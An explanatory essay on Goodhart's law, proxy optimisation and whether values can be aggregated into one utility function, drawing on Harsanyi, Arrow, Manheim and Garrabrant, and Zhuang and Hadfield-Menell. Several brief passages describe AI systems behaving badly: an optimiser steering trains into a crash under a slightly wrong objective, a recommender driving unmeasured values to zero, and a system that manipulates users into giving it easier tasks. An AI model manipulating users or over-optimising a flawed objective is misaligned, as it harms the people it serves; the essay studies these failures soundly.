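# Goodhart's law and the aggregation of values into a single utility function

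## Utility functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, but it is relevant to any plan that combines everything important into one number and then maximizes it. Much of utilitarian ethics takes this approach, as do cost-benefit analysis and the training of many AI systems.

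In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth imagines a university department that wants research success but measures publication count. At first, more papers mean more good research. But the members have limited time, and eventually the easiest way to produce one more paper is to stop worrying about whether the papers are significant or original. Journals start receiving many versions of the same paper, and research success declines even though the publication count keeps rising.

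In this example, the attributes, or separate dimensions of what matters, are volume, significance and originality. The true value is the department's full judgement of its research, taking every attribute into account. Publication count is a proxy, the function that the department maximises instead of true value. Neth calls it a subset proxy because it ignores at least one attribute.

A more careful department might also rate its papers for significance and originality, and take a weighted sum of the ratings. That sum would be an aggregate, a single function that combines several values (or, in other settings, the interests of several people). An aggregate can still be a proxy. The weights might treat ten minor papers as worth one important paper, when on reflection the department would want fifty. The sum rises with every attribute, so it leaves none out, but it ranks some outcomes wrongly.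 We will call this kind of proxy a tradeoff proxy. Neth gives the example of someone who does not know the right weights for two attributes and adds them unweighted.

### What a utility function is

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the same order will work, so three outcomes numbered 1, 2 and 3 could equally be numbered 1, 2 and 500. But the order alone doesn't determine whether a middling outcome for certain is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst. That also depends on the distances between the numbers. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, those preferences determine the distances.

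The axioms concern lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is as good to her as B, so nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. Independence, the least obvious of the four, requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C is, because the C part is the same in both.

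Anyone who satisfies all four has a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, is higher. The proof constructs this function by assigning utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. If a head of department is indifferent between a solid year and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best possible year and a 30% chance of the worst, the solid year has utility 0.7.

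The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary choices. Replacing the function *u* with *v* = *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Other transformations can change the ranking. Squaring the utilities, for instance, lowers the solid year from 0.7 to 0.49, so it ranks below a 60% chance of the best year instead of above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the function "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that preferences determine everything about it except its scale and zero point.

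For one person this freedom is harmless. For two it is a problem, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten leaves her preferences exactly as they were and gives her ten times the influence on the sum. Choosing the scales takes an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, and the four axioms do not provide one. (Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of people's utilities from axioms of this sort, leaves the same gap in the weights.)

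The axioms also do not specify the content of the utility function. Neth considers the suggestion that nobody needs a proxy, since a person who obeys the axioms maximises her own utility function whether or not she can write it down. He replies that this offers very little guidance, because an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone. Having the system learn people's preferences first seems no easier than constructing a good proxy.

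Whether rationality requires completeness is also open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not oblige her to have one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other requirements. This matters for anyone who wants to express values as a single number, because two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. No utility function can therefore represent incomparability, where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good.

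### Goodhart's remark and four mechanisms behind it

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The economist Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart meant real regularities, not spurious correlations. These regularities depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a central bank that starts using one to guide policy may change those institutions.

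The familiar version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities, where examination results were one of the measures. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits her with the generalisation, though Keith Hoskin had published a very similar statement in 1996.

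Neither version is directly about aggregates. Goodhart's regularities link separate quantities that have moved together in the past. An aggregate of values is more closely tied to true value, because its components are the things that matter, and a rise in one of them with the others held fixed is a real improvement. Anyone who cites Goodhart against a weighted sum therefore also has to show how the sum would diverge from true value.

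*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard list of ways Goodhart's law operates. In its model, *G* is the goal, *M* is the measure, and a regulator keeps only the states of the world in which *M* is above some threshold. Raising the threshold raises the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects outcomes that score high. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure makes the statistical relation between *M* and *G* collapse. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this.

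In regressional Goodhart, *M* equals *G* plus random error, so selecting for a high *M* selects partly for the error. A dean who funds the department with the highest sum of ratings for volume, significance and originality will usually fund one whose ratings were slightly inflated by luck. If goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the expected goal is only half as far above average as the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) are somewhat more hopeful in *Embedded Agency*. A Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards typical ones, removes the predictable overestimate, provided one can compute it and trusts its prior assumptions. It may not lead to a better choice, because it uses the same information.

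Extremal Goodhart arises when the highest scores lie far outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation between *M* and *G*. A formula that weights the number of papers and their significance may rank departments sensibly when they publish two papers per person a year, but absurdly when one department reaches forty. The formula may have been too simple from the start, as when a straight line fits only the middle of a curve, or the relation itself may change past a certain point. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially worrying because weak optimisation may not reveal it.

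Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, rain and umbrellas go together, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Similarly, if a research score adds citations to volume because significant work attracts citations, a department can raise its score by making its members cite one another, without making their work more significant. This can happen even to a regulator who understood the original relation perfectly well, because the regulator's own action breaks it.

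Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with their own goals. Once pay depends on the sum of volume and rated significance, researchers can split one finding into five papers and rate each other's work generously. Manheim and Garrabrant include two different situations under this heading. In the first, agents see which measure the regulator has chosen and manipulate the regulator's selection for their own ends. This is close to Campbell's law, according to which a social indicator attracts more corruption as more decisions depend on it. In the second, the regulator creates the motive by offering an incentive, as when British authorities in India supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes.

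Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds of Goodhart failure appear in roughly this order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Someone who has dealt with the early kinds may wrongly think the problem is solved.

### Two senses of proxy failure

"Maximising a proxy is bad" can mean that maximising the proxy does less good than maximising true value would have done, or that it makes things worse than they were before. People often conflate these two claims when they talk loosely about Goodhart's law.

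Neth gives a toy example of how a proxy can diverge from true value. The world has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, and true value is *x* + *y*. Resources allow only combinations with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, which make up the feasible set. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* and *y* are both about 3.32. If someone maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, happiness reaches about 4.25 and beauty is zero. True value is then also about 4.25, roughly 2.4 less than was attainable.

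Whether maximising the crude proxy leaves people worse off depends on where they start. If the world starts with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing. Even then, stopping early would have been better. If happiness rises from 2 while beauty stays at 2, true value climbs to 6 before the resources run out. After that, each further gain in happiness requires a loss of beauty that outweighs it.

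Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the value of the best feasible outcome minus the value of the proxy's outcome, and the actual proxy loss as the value of the status quo minus the value of the proxy's outcome. The ideal loss can never be negative, because no feasible outcome is better than the best one. The claim that proxies produce an ideal loss is therefore close to trivial, and it is a weak objection to using them. People use proxies because finding and maximising true value is impossible or takes many resources, and if those resources are worth more than the ideal loss, the proxy is the better choice. The actual loss can be positive or negative, so the claim that it will be positive under enough optimisation is substantive and needs an argument.

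The four mechanisms do not supply that argument by themselves. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple regressional model, stricter selection on the score still raises the expected value of the goal, but by less than it raises the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly distinguishes a weak regime, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong one, in which it lowers the true goal. Which regime applies depends on how the error behaves at its extremes.

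### The central argument

The case against maximising a single aggregate, in the second and stronger sense, can take this form:

1. True value depends on many attributes.
2. Any aggregate that people can write down and use simplifies true value, by leaving attributes out or by exchanging them at the wrong rates.
3. Strong optimisation of the aggregate pushes the world towards outcomes where the simplification makes a large difference.
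4. What the simplification removed matters so much that the gains on the aggregate do not make up for its loss.
5. Therefore strong optimisation of the aggregate eventually lowers true value.

Few people in this debate reject the first premise. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters might, but even that view allows for many attributes, since each person's happiness can count as a separate one.

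Neth supports the second premise with a dilemma. Broad utility functions, which respond to many features of the world, may well capture what people value, but nobody can write them down. Narrow ones, such as money, are easy to write down but implausible as accounts of value. A defender of aggregation can fairly answer that a utility function need not be crude, because it can include fairness and justice as further attributes, and Neth agrees. Researchers disagree about how much a single function can capture. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a reward function can fully describe human preferences, and that later work by Skalse and Abate and by Pitis challenges this under particular formalisations. That dispute is about whether a complete function exists. The second premise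 concerns only the functions that people can actually use, so it could still hold if Silver and colleagues are right. If their critics are right, the more basic problem is treating true value as one function at all.

Cross and colleagues also illustrate the third premise with an agent that controls two railway switches, which makes four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains crash, at 0. The agent's function matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0. It is right about three of the four states, but a strong optimiser will choose the crash. They prove that, in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a test that tolerates an error about even one state can let through a function whose optimisation drives human value to its minimum. The proof shows that such functions exist,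 but not how often a real training process would produce one, which seems to be the most important question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that Goodhart's mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful or every increase in optimisation a loss, and there are constructed "reverse Goodhart" cases in which harder optimisation helps.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Neth's own, shorter argument starts from a theorem published in 2020 by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. According to the theorem, maximising a subset proxy drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. Neth points out that the theorem does not imply that this is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition to close the gap, but Neth thinks it is the wrong one, because it guarantees a loss only if the omitted attributes can fall low enough, and because it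 excludes any true value that has a lower bound, though proxies can plainly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He would rather assume that the current world is at least somewhat balanced, so that driving some neglected attribute to its minimum would make things worse.

That is plausible for the department, where no number of papers seems to make up for their being worthless. It is less obvious when an aggregate omits only something minor, or when the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. It also does not apply directly to a tradeoff proxy, which omits nothing, so the loss would have to come from the exchange rates alone.

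## The case for one utility function and its premises

A utility function that included every attribute, with the right trade-offs between them, would rank outcomes exactly as true value does, so maximising it could do no harm. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that such a function exists, for the case where the attributes are different people's welfare.

Suppose a town council has one empty plot. Ann wants a park (P), Ben wants shops (R), and the council could also build a small park with a few shops (Q). The first two rows of the table give Ann's and Ben's utilities, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. The other rows show the sums, first with these utilities unchanged and then with one person's scale doubled.

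| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sum, Ann's scale doubled | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Sum, Ben's scale doubled | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

Many people would pick Q because it gives both Ann and Ben something, but the plain sum ranks Q last. Harsanyi's theorem is a reason to doubt that adding loses anything here, such as fairness.

### Harsanyi's theorem

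Critics had attacked the old idea that social welfare is the sum of people's utilities. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended a looser one, in which social welfare can be any function of economic and social variables that fits a person's ethical judgements. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a few modest requirements almost determine the function's form.

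The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed, finite population and a finite set of outcomes. Each person has a ranking of lotteries over those outcomes, according to how good they are for that person. There is also an overall ranking, which we can think of as belonging to an impartial planner. The premises are:

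- **Individual rationality:** each person's ranking obeys the expected-utility axioms.
- **Planner rationality:** the planner's ranking obeys them too.
- **Unanimity:** if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the planner ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the planner ranks it higher.

It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of *W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the people's utility functions and the weights *w* can all be positive. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) adds that a weaker form of unanimity, which requires only that the planner be indifferent when everyone else is, still yields a weighted sum, but the weights are not guaranteed to be positive. It also notes that Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete. Later authors supplied rigorous proofs.

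In the example of Ann and Ben, a coin flip between the park and the shops gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. This is better for Ann than the compromise, Q, which gives her 0.4, and exactly as good for Ben. By unanimity, the planner must prefer the coin flip to Q. A rational planner values the coin flip at the average of its two outcomes, so at least one of those outcomes must be as good as the coin flip or better, and the planner must rank it above Q. No positive weights make Q the best option, and a planner who chooses it violates one of the premises.

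The general proof uses the same premises. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the planner. The planner's utility *W* therefore depends only on the individual expected utilities. In a half-and-half mix of two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of its values in the two lotteries, and planner rationality implies the same for *W*. Other proportions give the corresponding weighted averages. So *W* must be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. Nonlinear formulas, such as multiplying people's utilities or taking only the smallest one, violate the premises if the planner applies them to outcomes.

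If the premises are right, the complaint that a sum reduces many values to one number is much weaker. Anyone who satisfies them already ranks outcomes by a weighted sum, even if she doesn't think of it that way, so writing the sum down loses nothing from her ranking. A utility can also include more than people might assume. If Ann would be upset to get her park at Ben's expense, her utility for the park should already be lower.

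The individual rankings in the proof don't have to belong to people. If we replace Ann and Ben with happiness and beauty, it follows that a rational planner adds those up too, but the premises are harder to believe in this version. Suppose one coin flip leads to a world that is either both happy and beautiful or neither, and another leads to a world that is either happy and ugly or miserable and beautiful. Each attribute has the same chances in both flips, so the unanimity premise requires the planner to be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks beauty is worth little when nobody is happy enough to enjoy it will prefer the first flip. A weighted sum of the two attributes can't represent her view, but a single utility function can if it includes a term for their combination.

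### Fair lotteries and the planner's axioms

The most famous objection to planner rationality is that it leaves no room for fair procedures. Diamond (1967) raised it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with a donated kidney. Two patients need the kidney equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long, so giving it to either would be equally good. By the independence axiom, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them, so flipping a coin is no better than giving the kidney to one of the patients outright. But most people think flipping the coin is better, because it gives both patients a chance.

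The philosopher John Broome replies that the outcomes are described in too little detail. Going without a kidney after a fair draw is different from going without one because nobody considered you. If the second patient's utility is lower when she has been treated unfairly, the coin flip ranks higher, and both the axioms and the sum can be kept. Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree, but point out that this leaves open how exactly to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Redescription also risks making the axioms empty, because a theorist who may redescribe outcomes without limit can make almost any pattern of choice look rational.

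Harsanyi answered in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but drop independence for the planner. They require instead that if the planner is indifferent between two lotteries, mixing them one-third to two-thirds is as good as mixing them two-thirds to one-third. They also require that if the planner is indifferent between two options but people disagree about which is better for them, the planner prefers a coin flip to either option. Given unanimity and continuity, these conditions hold exactly when the planner maximises a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities, one that favours balance between people.

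For two people, *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂ is a function of this kind. Giving the kidney to one patient outright scores 1, and the coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. The same function gives Ann and Ben's compromise 1.1, against 1 for the park or the shops, so it agrees with people who thought the plain sum was unfair to Q. (A coin flip between the park and the shops still beats Q, as unanimity requires.)

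Under this solution, the planner seems to have a reason to flip again if the coin lands in favour of the first patient, because giving her the kidney now looks like giving it to her outright. The natural answer is that the second patient has already had his chance. But then a kidney awarded after a fair draw is a different outcome from one awarded without a draw, which was Broome's original point.

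Bradley and Stefánsson try to explain the value of the lottery by what is good for each patient. A 50% chance of getting a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If so, adding up how good each option is for each patient favours the coin flip. The most common alternatives to expected utility theory, which weight an outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes, can accommodate this only with assumptions that seem ad hoc. Bradley and Stefánsson think a theory that counts chances among the things people value does better.

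All of these answers leave the planner with one function to maximise. Broome changes what the outcomes include, Epstein and Segal change the formula, and Bradley and Stefánsson change the account of how people value risk. Diamond's example is therefore good evidence against adding up crudely described benefits, but much weaker evidence against having a single utility function.

### Is unanimity harmless?

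People can agree for bad reasons, so even a rule that only requires the planner to agree when everyone else does is open to objection. Two men might both want to fight a duel because each is 90% sure that he will win. Greaves mentions Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming lotteries with probabilities that everyone accepts, which limits how directly it applies to real disagreements.

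People who value equality for its own sake have another reason to reject unanimity about gambles. The coin flip between the park and the shops gives Ann and Ben equal prospects, but it is certain to leave one of them with everything and the other with nothing. An egalitarian may therefore prefer Q. The usual reply is that this preference helps no one, since the coin flip is better for Ann and no worse for Ben.

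Unanimity also excludes everything except how well off people are. Suppose two outcomes are equally good for everyone, but in one of them Ann has broken a promise to Ben. The planner has to be indifferent between them. Some utilitarians accept this and say that broken promises are bad because of their effects on people. Many others are more confident that breaking promises is wrong than of any such explanation. If they are right, a sum of welfare is a subset proxy, and promise-keeping is one of the attributes it ignores. Adding the missing attribute might fix this, though a rule against breaking promises oneself is not obviously the same as a preference for outcomes with fewer broken promises.

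### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The numbers in Harsanyi's sum come from people's rankings of lotteries, and nothing in the theorem shows that these numbers measure well-being.

Ann's utility for Q is 0.4 because, for her, Q is as good as a 40% chance of the park and a 60% chance of the shops. Perhaps Q would give her only 0.16 of the well-being that the park would, and her utility for Q is higher than that because she dislikes risk. Her utilities would then be the square roots of her well-being. If the same is true of Ben, the planner is adding up square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. This is prioritarianism, one of utilitarianism's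 main rivals. So Harsanyi may have proved only that the planner adds up utilities, which may not measure well-being.

Harsanyi saw no real issue here and replied that Sen was proposing to act like a utilitarian while avoiding the word, an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but may still have been right that there was no real issue. Her tentative view is that, before decision theory, the older utilitarians could say that one life went better than another, but words such as "well-being" did not settle exactly how much better. If so, Ann's 0.16 was not a separate fact that the 0.4 could misrepresent. Harsanyi could use lotteries to make a vague term precise, then ask whether utilitarianism, stated precisely, was true.

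This dispute does little to weaken the idea of a single utility function, because both sides grant that the planner maximises a sum and disagree about what to call its parts. It matters more in practice, because a government that measures well-being with a questionnaire and adds up the answers can appeal to Harsanyi's theorem only if the questionnaire reproduces the numbers that people's rankings of lotteries would give.

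### Values that cannot be compared

The completeness axiom is a more serious difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary abroad, would decide the choice, but for many people it would not. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this failure of small improvements to decide a choice as the mark of incommensurable options. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks such options are still comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". A utility function can't represent either view, because it ranks every option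 as better than, worse than or equal to any other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments indicating that people have such gaps in their preferences. They conclude that a utility function at best approximates what a person prefers. In their model of human decisions, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, and then tries to weigh the results against each other before deciding, but the weighing sometimes produces no answer.

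One defence of completeness is that gaps in people's preferences make them exploitable. Suppose a traveller holds a ticket to A+, a slightly better version of A, and cannot compare either with B. She has no objection to swapping A+ for B and then B for A, so she could end up with A, which is worse than what she started with. Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with an argument of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Elliott Thornley's reply that the traveller can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, so after giving up A+ she would refuse A. Gustafsson's argument depends on the premise that her past choices should not affect what is rational for her now, and it is not clear why someone with gaps in her preferences should accept that.

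Another reply is that gaps are really ignorance. Perhaps one country would be better for her and she does not know which. This is probably true of many hard choices, but it is difficult to see how anyone could show that it is true of all. A more practical reply is that people have to choose anyway. A government that funds museums and hospitals does trade one for the other at some rate, whether or not it admits this, but choosing a rate does not show that the rate is right.

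If completeness is false, a planner may not rank some options against each other. One way to describe such a planner is to use a set of utility functions, and to say that one option is better than another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. If someone picks one function from the set and maximises it, the result may be arbitrary, but no available option is better, because a better option would have to rank higher on every function, including the one just maximised. So maximisation can settle questions that people have left open, but incomparability does not by itself show that maximisation makes things worse.

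Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to AI systems that assign one number to every career or form of society, because such systems would steer people towards the highest-scoring ones before they had formed a preference. Letting the utility function vary with the task is not enough, because a system that adds up its rewards across tasks has a reason to manipulate its users into giving it easier tasks. They suggest systems whose preferences are complete within a sequence of tasks but incomplete between different sequences. Such a system would do each task well without trying to influence which task comes next. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and they do not claim that a system with complete preferences could never be safe.

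### Who sets the weights?

Even if every premise holds, the theorem does not determine the weights, and the choice of weights can change the result. In the table, doubling Ann's scale makes the park win, and doubling Ben's makes the shops win. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi needed interpersonal comparisons of utility to get equal weights.

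Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that people compare utility between persons all the time. Someone who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert will ask which of her friends would enjoy it most. She is comparing differences in utility, or how much each friend would gain, and this is the only kind of comparison needed to sum utilities. A rule that helps whoever is worst off, like John Rawls's, requires comparing levels of utility instead.

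Harsanyi justifies interpersonal comparisons of utility by arguing that the same psychological laws determine how each person's character and circumstances together produce their utility. If we knew those laws, we could work out how much Ben would gain from a row of shops. We know very little about them, so our estimates will often be wrong, especially for people from very different backgrounds, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Harsanyi accepts that some cases are hard, such as judging whether admirers of an obscure form of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends such comparisons and uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice.

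Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights. A rational person who had to choose between the park and the shops, with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben, would maximise the average of Ann's and Ben's utilities. This is an attractive picture of impartiality, but it still requires comparing utilities between people, because the person choosing must already judge how being Ann with a park compares with being Ben with shops.

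Those who doubt that anyone can make these judgements sometimes set the scales by a formula. Range normalisation gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, as in the table. The result depends on which options are on the list, even though the method looks fair. For example, a rubbish dump might be added to the list. Ann thinks the dump is as much worse than the shops as the shops are worse than the park, and Ben thinks it is as bad as the park. The dump is now Ann's worst option and gets 0, so her utilities for P, Q and R become 1, 0.7 and 0.5. Ben's stay the same. The sums are now 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so adding the dump, which neither of them wanted, makes the shops win.

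Variance normalisation stretches or shrinks each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same spread around their average. For the original three options, this gives sums of about 2.43 for the park, 2.20 for the compromise and 2.45 for the shops. The tie becomes a narrow win for Ben only because Ann's utilities were slightly more spread out than his and the method shrank them. Under range normalisation, a person can gain influence by exaggerating, reporting every option as either perfect or terrible. Variance normalisation discourages this because extreme reports increase the variance and are scaled down. Like range normalisation, though, it depends on the list of options. Each method replaces a judgement about Ann and Ben with a convention, which can give the wrong weights if there are right ones.

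### Arrow's theorem

People often cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow as proof that aggregation is impossible. Suppose there are at least three options and the planner knows only how each person ranks them. Arrow asked for a rule that turns every possible combination of rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, which rules out effects like that of the rubbish dump. No one person should dictate the result. Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

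Majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking. If three people rank the options PQR, QRP and RPQ, then majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, which is a cycle.

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Ann ranks the options PQR and Ben ranks them RQP. They would rank them the same way if both thought the compromise, Q, was nearly perfect and gave it 0.9. Q's total would then be 1.8, and it would win easily. Arrow's planner cannot distinguish that situation from the one in the table. In 1970 Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if planners know each person's utilities but cannot compare them between people. If planners can compare differences in utility between people, adding up utilities meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Arrow's theorem is therefore a good reason to think that aggregation needs interpersonal comparisons, but it leaves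 open whether anyone can make them.

### Utility monsters and very large groups

Even with the right weights, a sum can give results that many people find absurd. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being who gains far more from every sacrifice than anyone else loses. A planner who maximises the sum would give everything to the monster.

No such being is known to exist, but large groups can have a similar effect. Suppose the planner would take one cent from Ann to spare one hen a life in a cage. Ann would rather face a one-in-a-billion risk of losing her house than lose the cent for certain. By unanimity, the planner should then accept that risk to her house to spare one hen. Now suppose the planner gives equal weight to each of a billion hens. Sparing one at random gives each hen a one-in-a-billion chance. So does a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing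 them all, in which Ann loses her house exactly when the hens are spared. Everyone's chances are the same as before, so the planner must accept this lottery too. By independence, if a one-in-a-billion chance of a package is better than nothing, so is the package itself, which means the planner must take Ann's house to spare a billion hens.

A critic can avoid this conclusion by giving hens no weight at all, but a very small positive weight only raises the number of hens required. The same reasoning applies to people in distant countries, and it would apply to future people if the theorem covered them. (It assumes a fixed population, so by itself it does not imply the repugnant conclusion, on which enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones.)

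Utilitarians often reply that large groups should dominate. If sparing one hen is worth a cent, it is not clear why the billionth hen should be worth less than the first, since it suffers just as much. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and someone may feel about as strongly about a thousand as about a million. Earlier utilitarians who gave full weight to slaves and prisoners also reached conclusions that many of their contemporaries rejected. When people imagine the monster, they may be picturing an ordinary greedy person, but the example requires someone whose joys are vastly greater than theirs. These replies weaken the intuitions against the sum but do not quite remove them, because it is still hard to believe that everyone else should live in misery for one being's sake.

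Range normalisation makes a utility monster impossible, because nobody's utility can exceed 1, but large groups can still outweigh small ones. If a policy is the worst option for two people, range normalisation also gives both the same utility, even if one suffers agony and the other is only mildly annoyed.

Mistakes in the weights also matter more when groups are large. If the planner values sparing a hen at one cent when the right figure is a hundredth of a cent, the mistake hardly matters for one hen. For a billion hens, the total comes to ten million dollars instead of a hundred thousand, which could easily decide whether Ann keeps her house. An observer who sees only the bad result might blame the adding, although adding with the right weight would have given the right answer.

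If the premises of Harsanyi's theorem held and the weights were correct, the resulting aggregate would match true value on every outcome, and maximising it could not be harmful under any amount of optimisation pressure. If maximising some number lowered true value, that number would have to be a different aggregate, one that left something out or weighted something wrongly.

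## Aggregates that leave a value out

The simplest way for an aggregate to go wrong is to omit a value. If the town council adds up Ann's and Ben's utilities with perfect weights but forgets a third resident, its sum is a subset proxy. The omission might hardly matter, or it might ruin the third resident. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when maximising a subset proxy leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The paper is about a person giving an objective to a robot, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that. Neth also applies it to people who care about education and measure test scores.

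### The model

The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute, and each attribute has a lower bound. Raising one attribute while the others stay the same increases both true value and resource use. A state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a fixed limit, so at some point raising one attribute requires lowering another.

The proxy also rises with each of its attributes, but it includes only some of the attributes that make up true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the others "unmentioned". An optimiser moves the world gradually from its starting state through other feasible states. It can take any route as long as the proxy score eventually gets as high as the resources allow, so the results hold for any algorithm that optimises the proxy completely.

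Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of these four attributes. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

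Suppose the platform starts by listing posts in order of date, with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. True value is 16, and the squares add to 80, which leaves some room for improvement. The system can raise revenue and engagement quality to about 3.7 each without changing the other two, which brings true value to about 19.5. After that, it can only raise them by taking attention away from diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. True value is then about 14.1, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern of a rise, a plateau and a fall, and report that true value ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

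### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles in some state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound there. Suppose the recommendation system had settled in a state with some diversity left. Reducing diversity slightly would free some attention and leave the proxy score unchanged, because diversity isn't part of the proxy. The system could then use that attention to raise revenue, which would raise the score, so it had not settled after all. Diversity falls to its lower bound even though the score doesn't penalise it, because it uses resources and adds nothing to the score.

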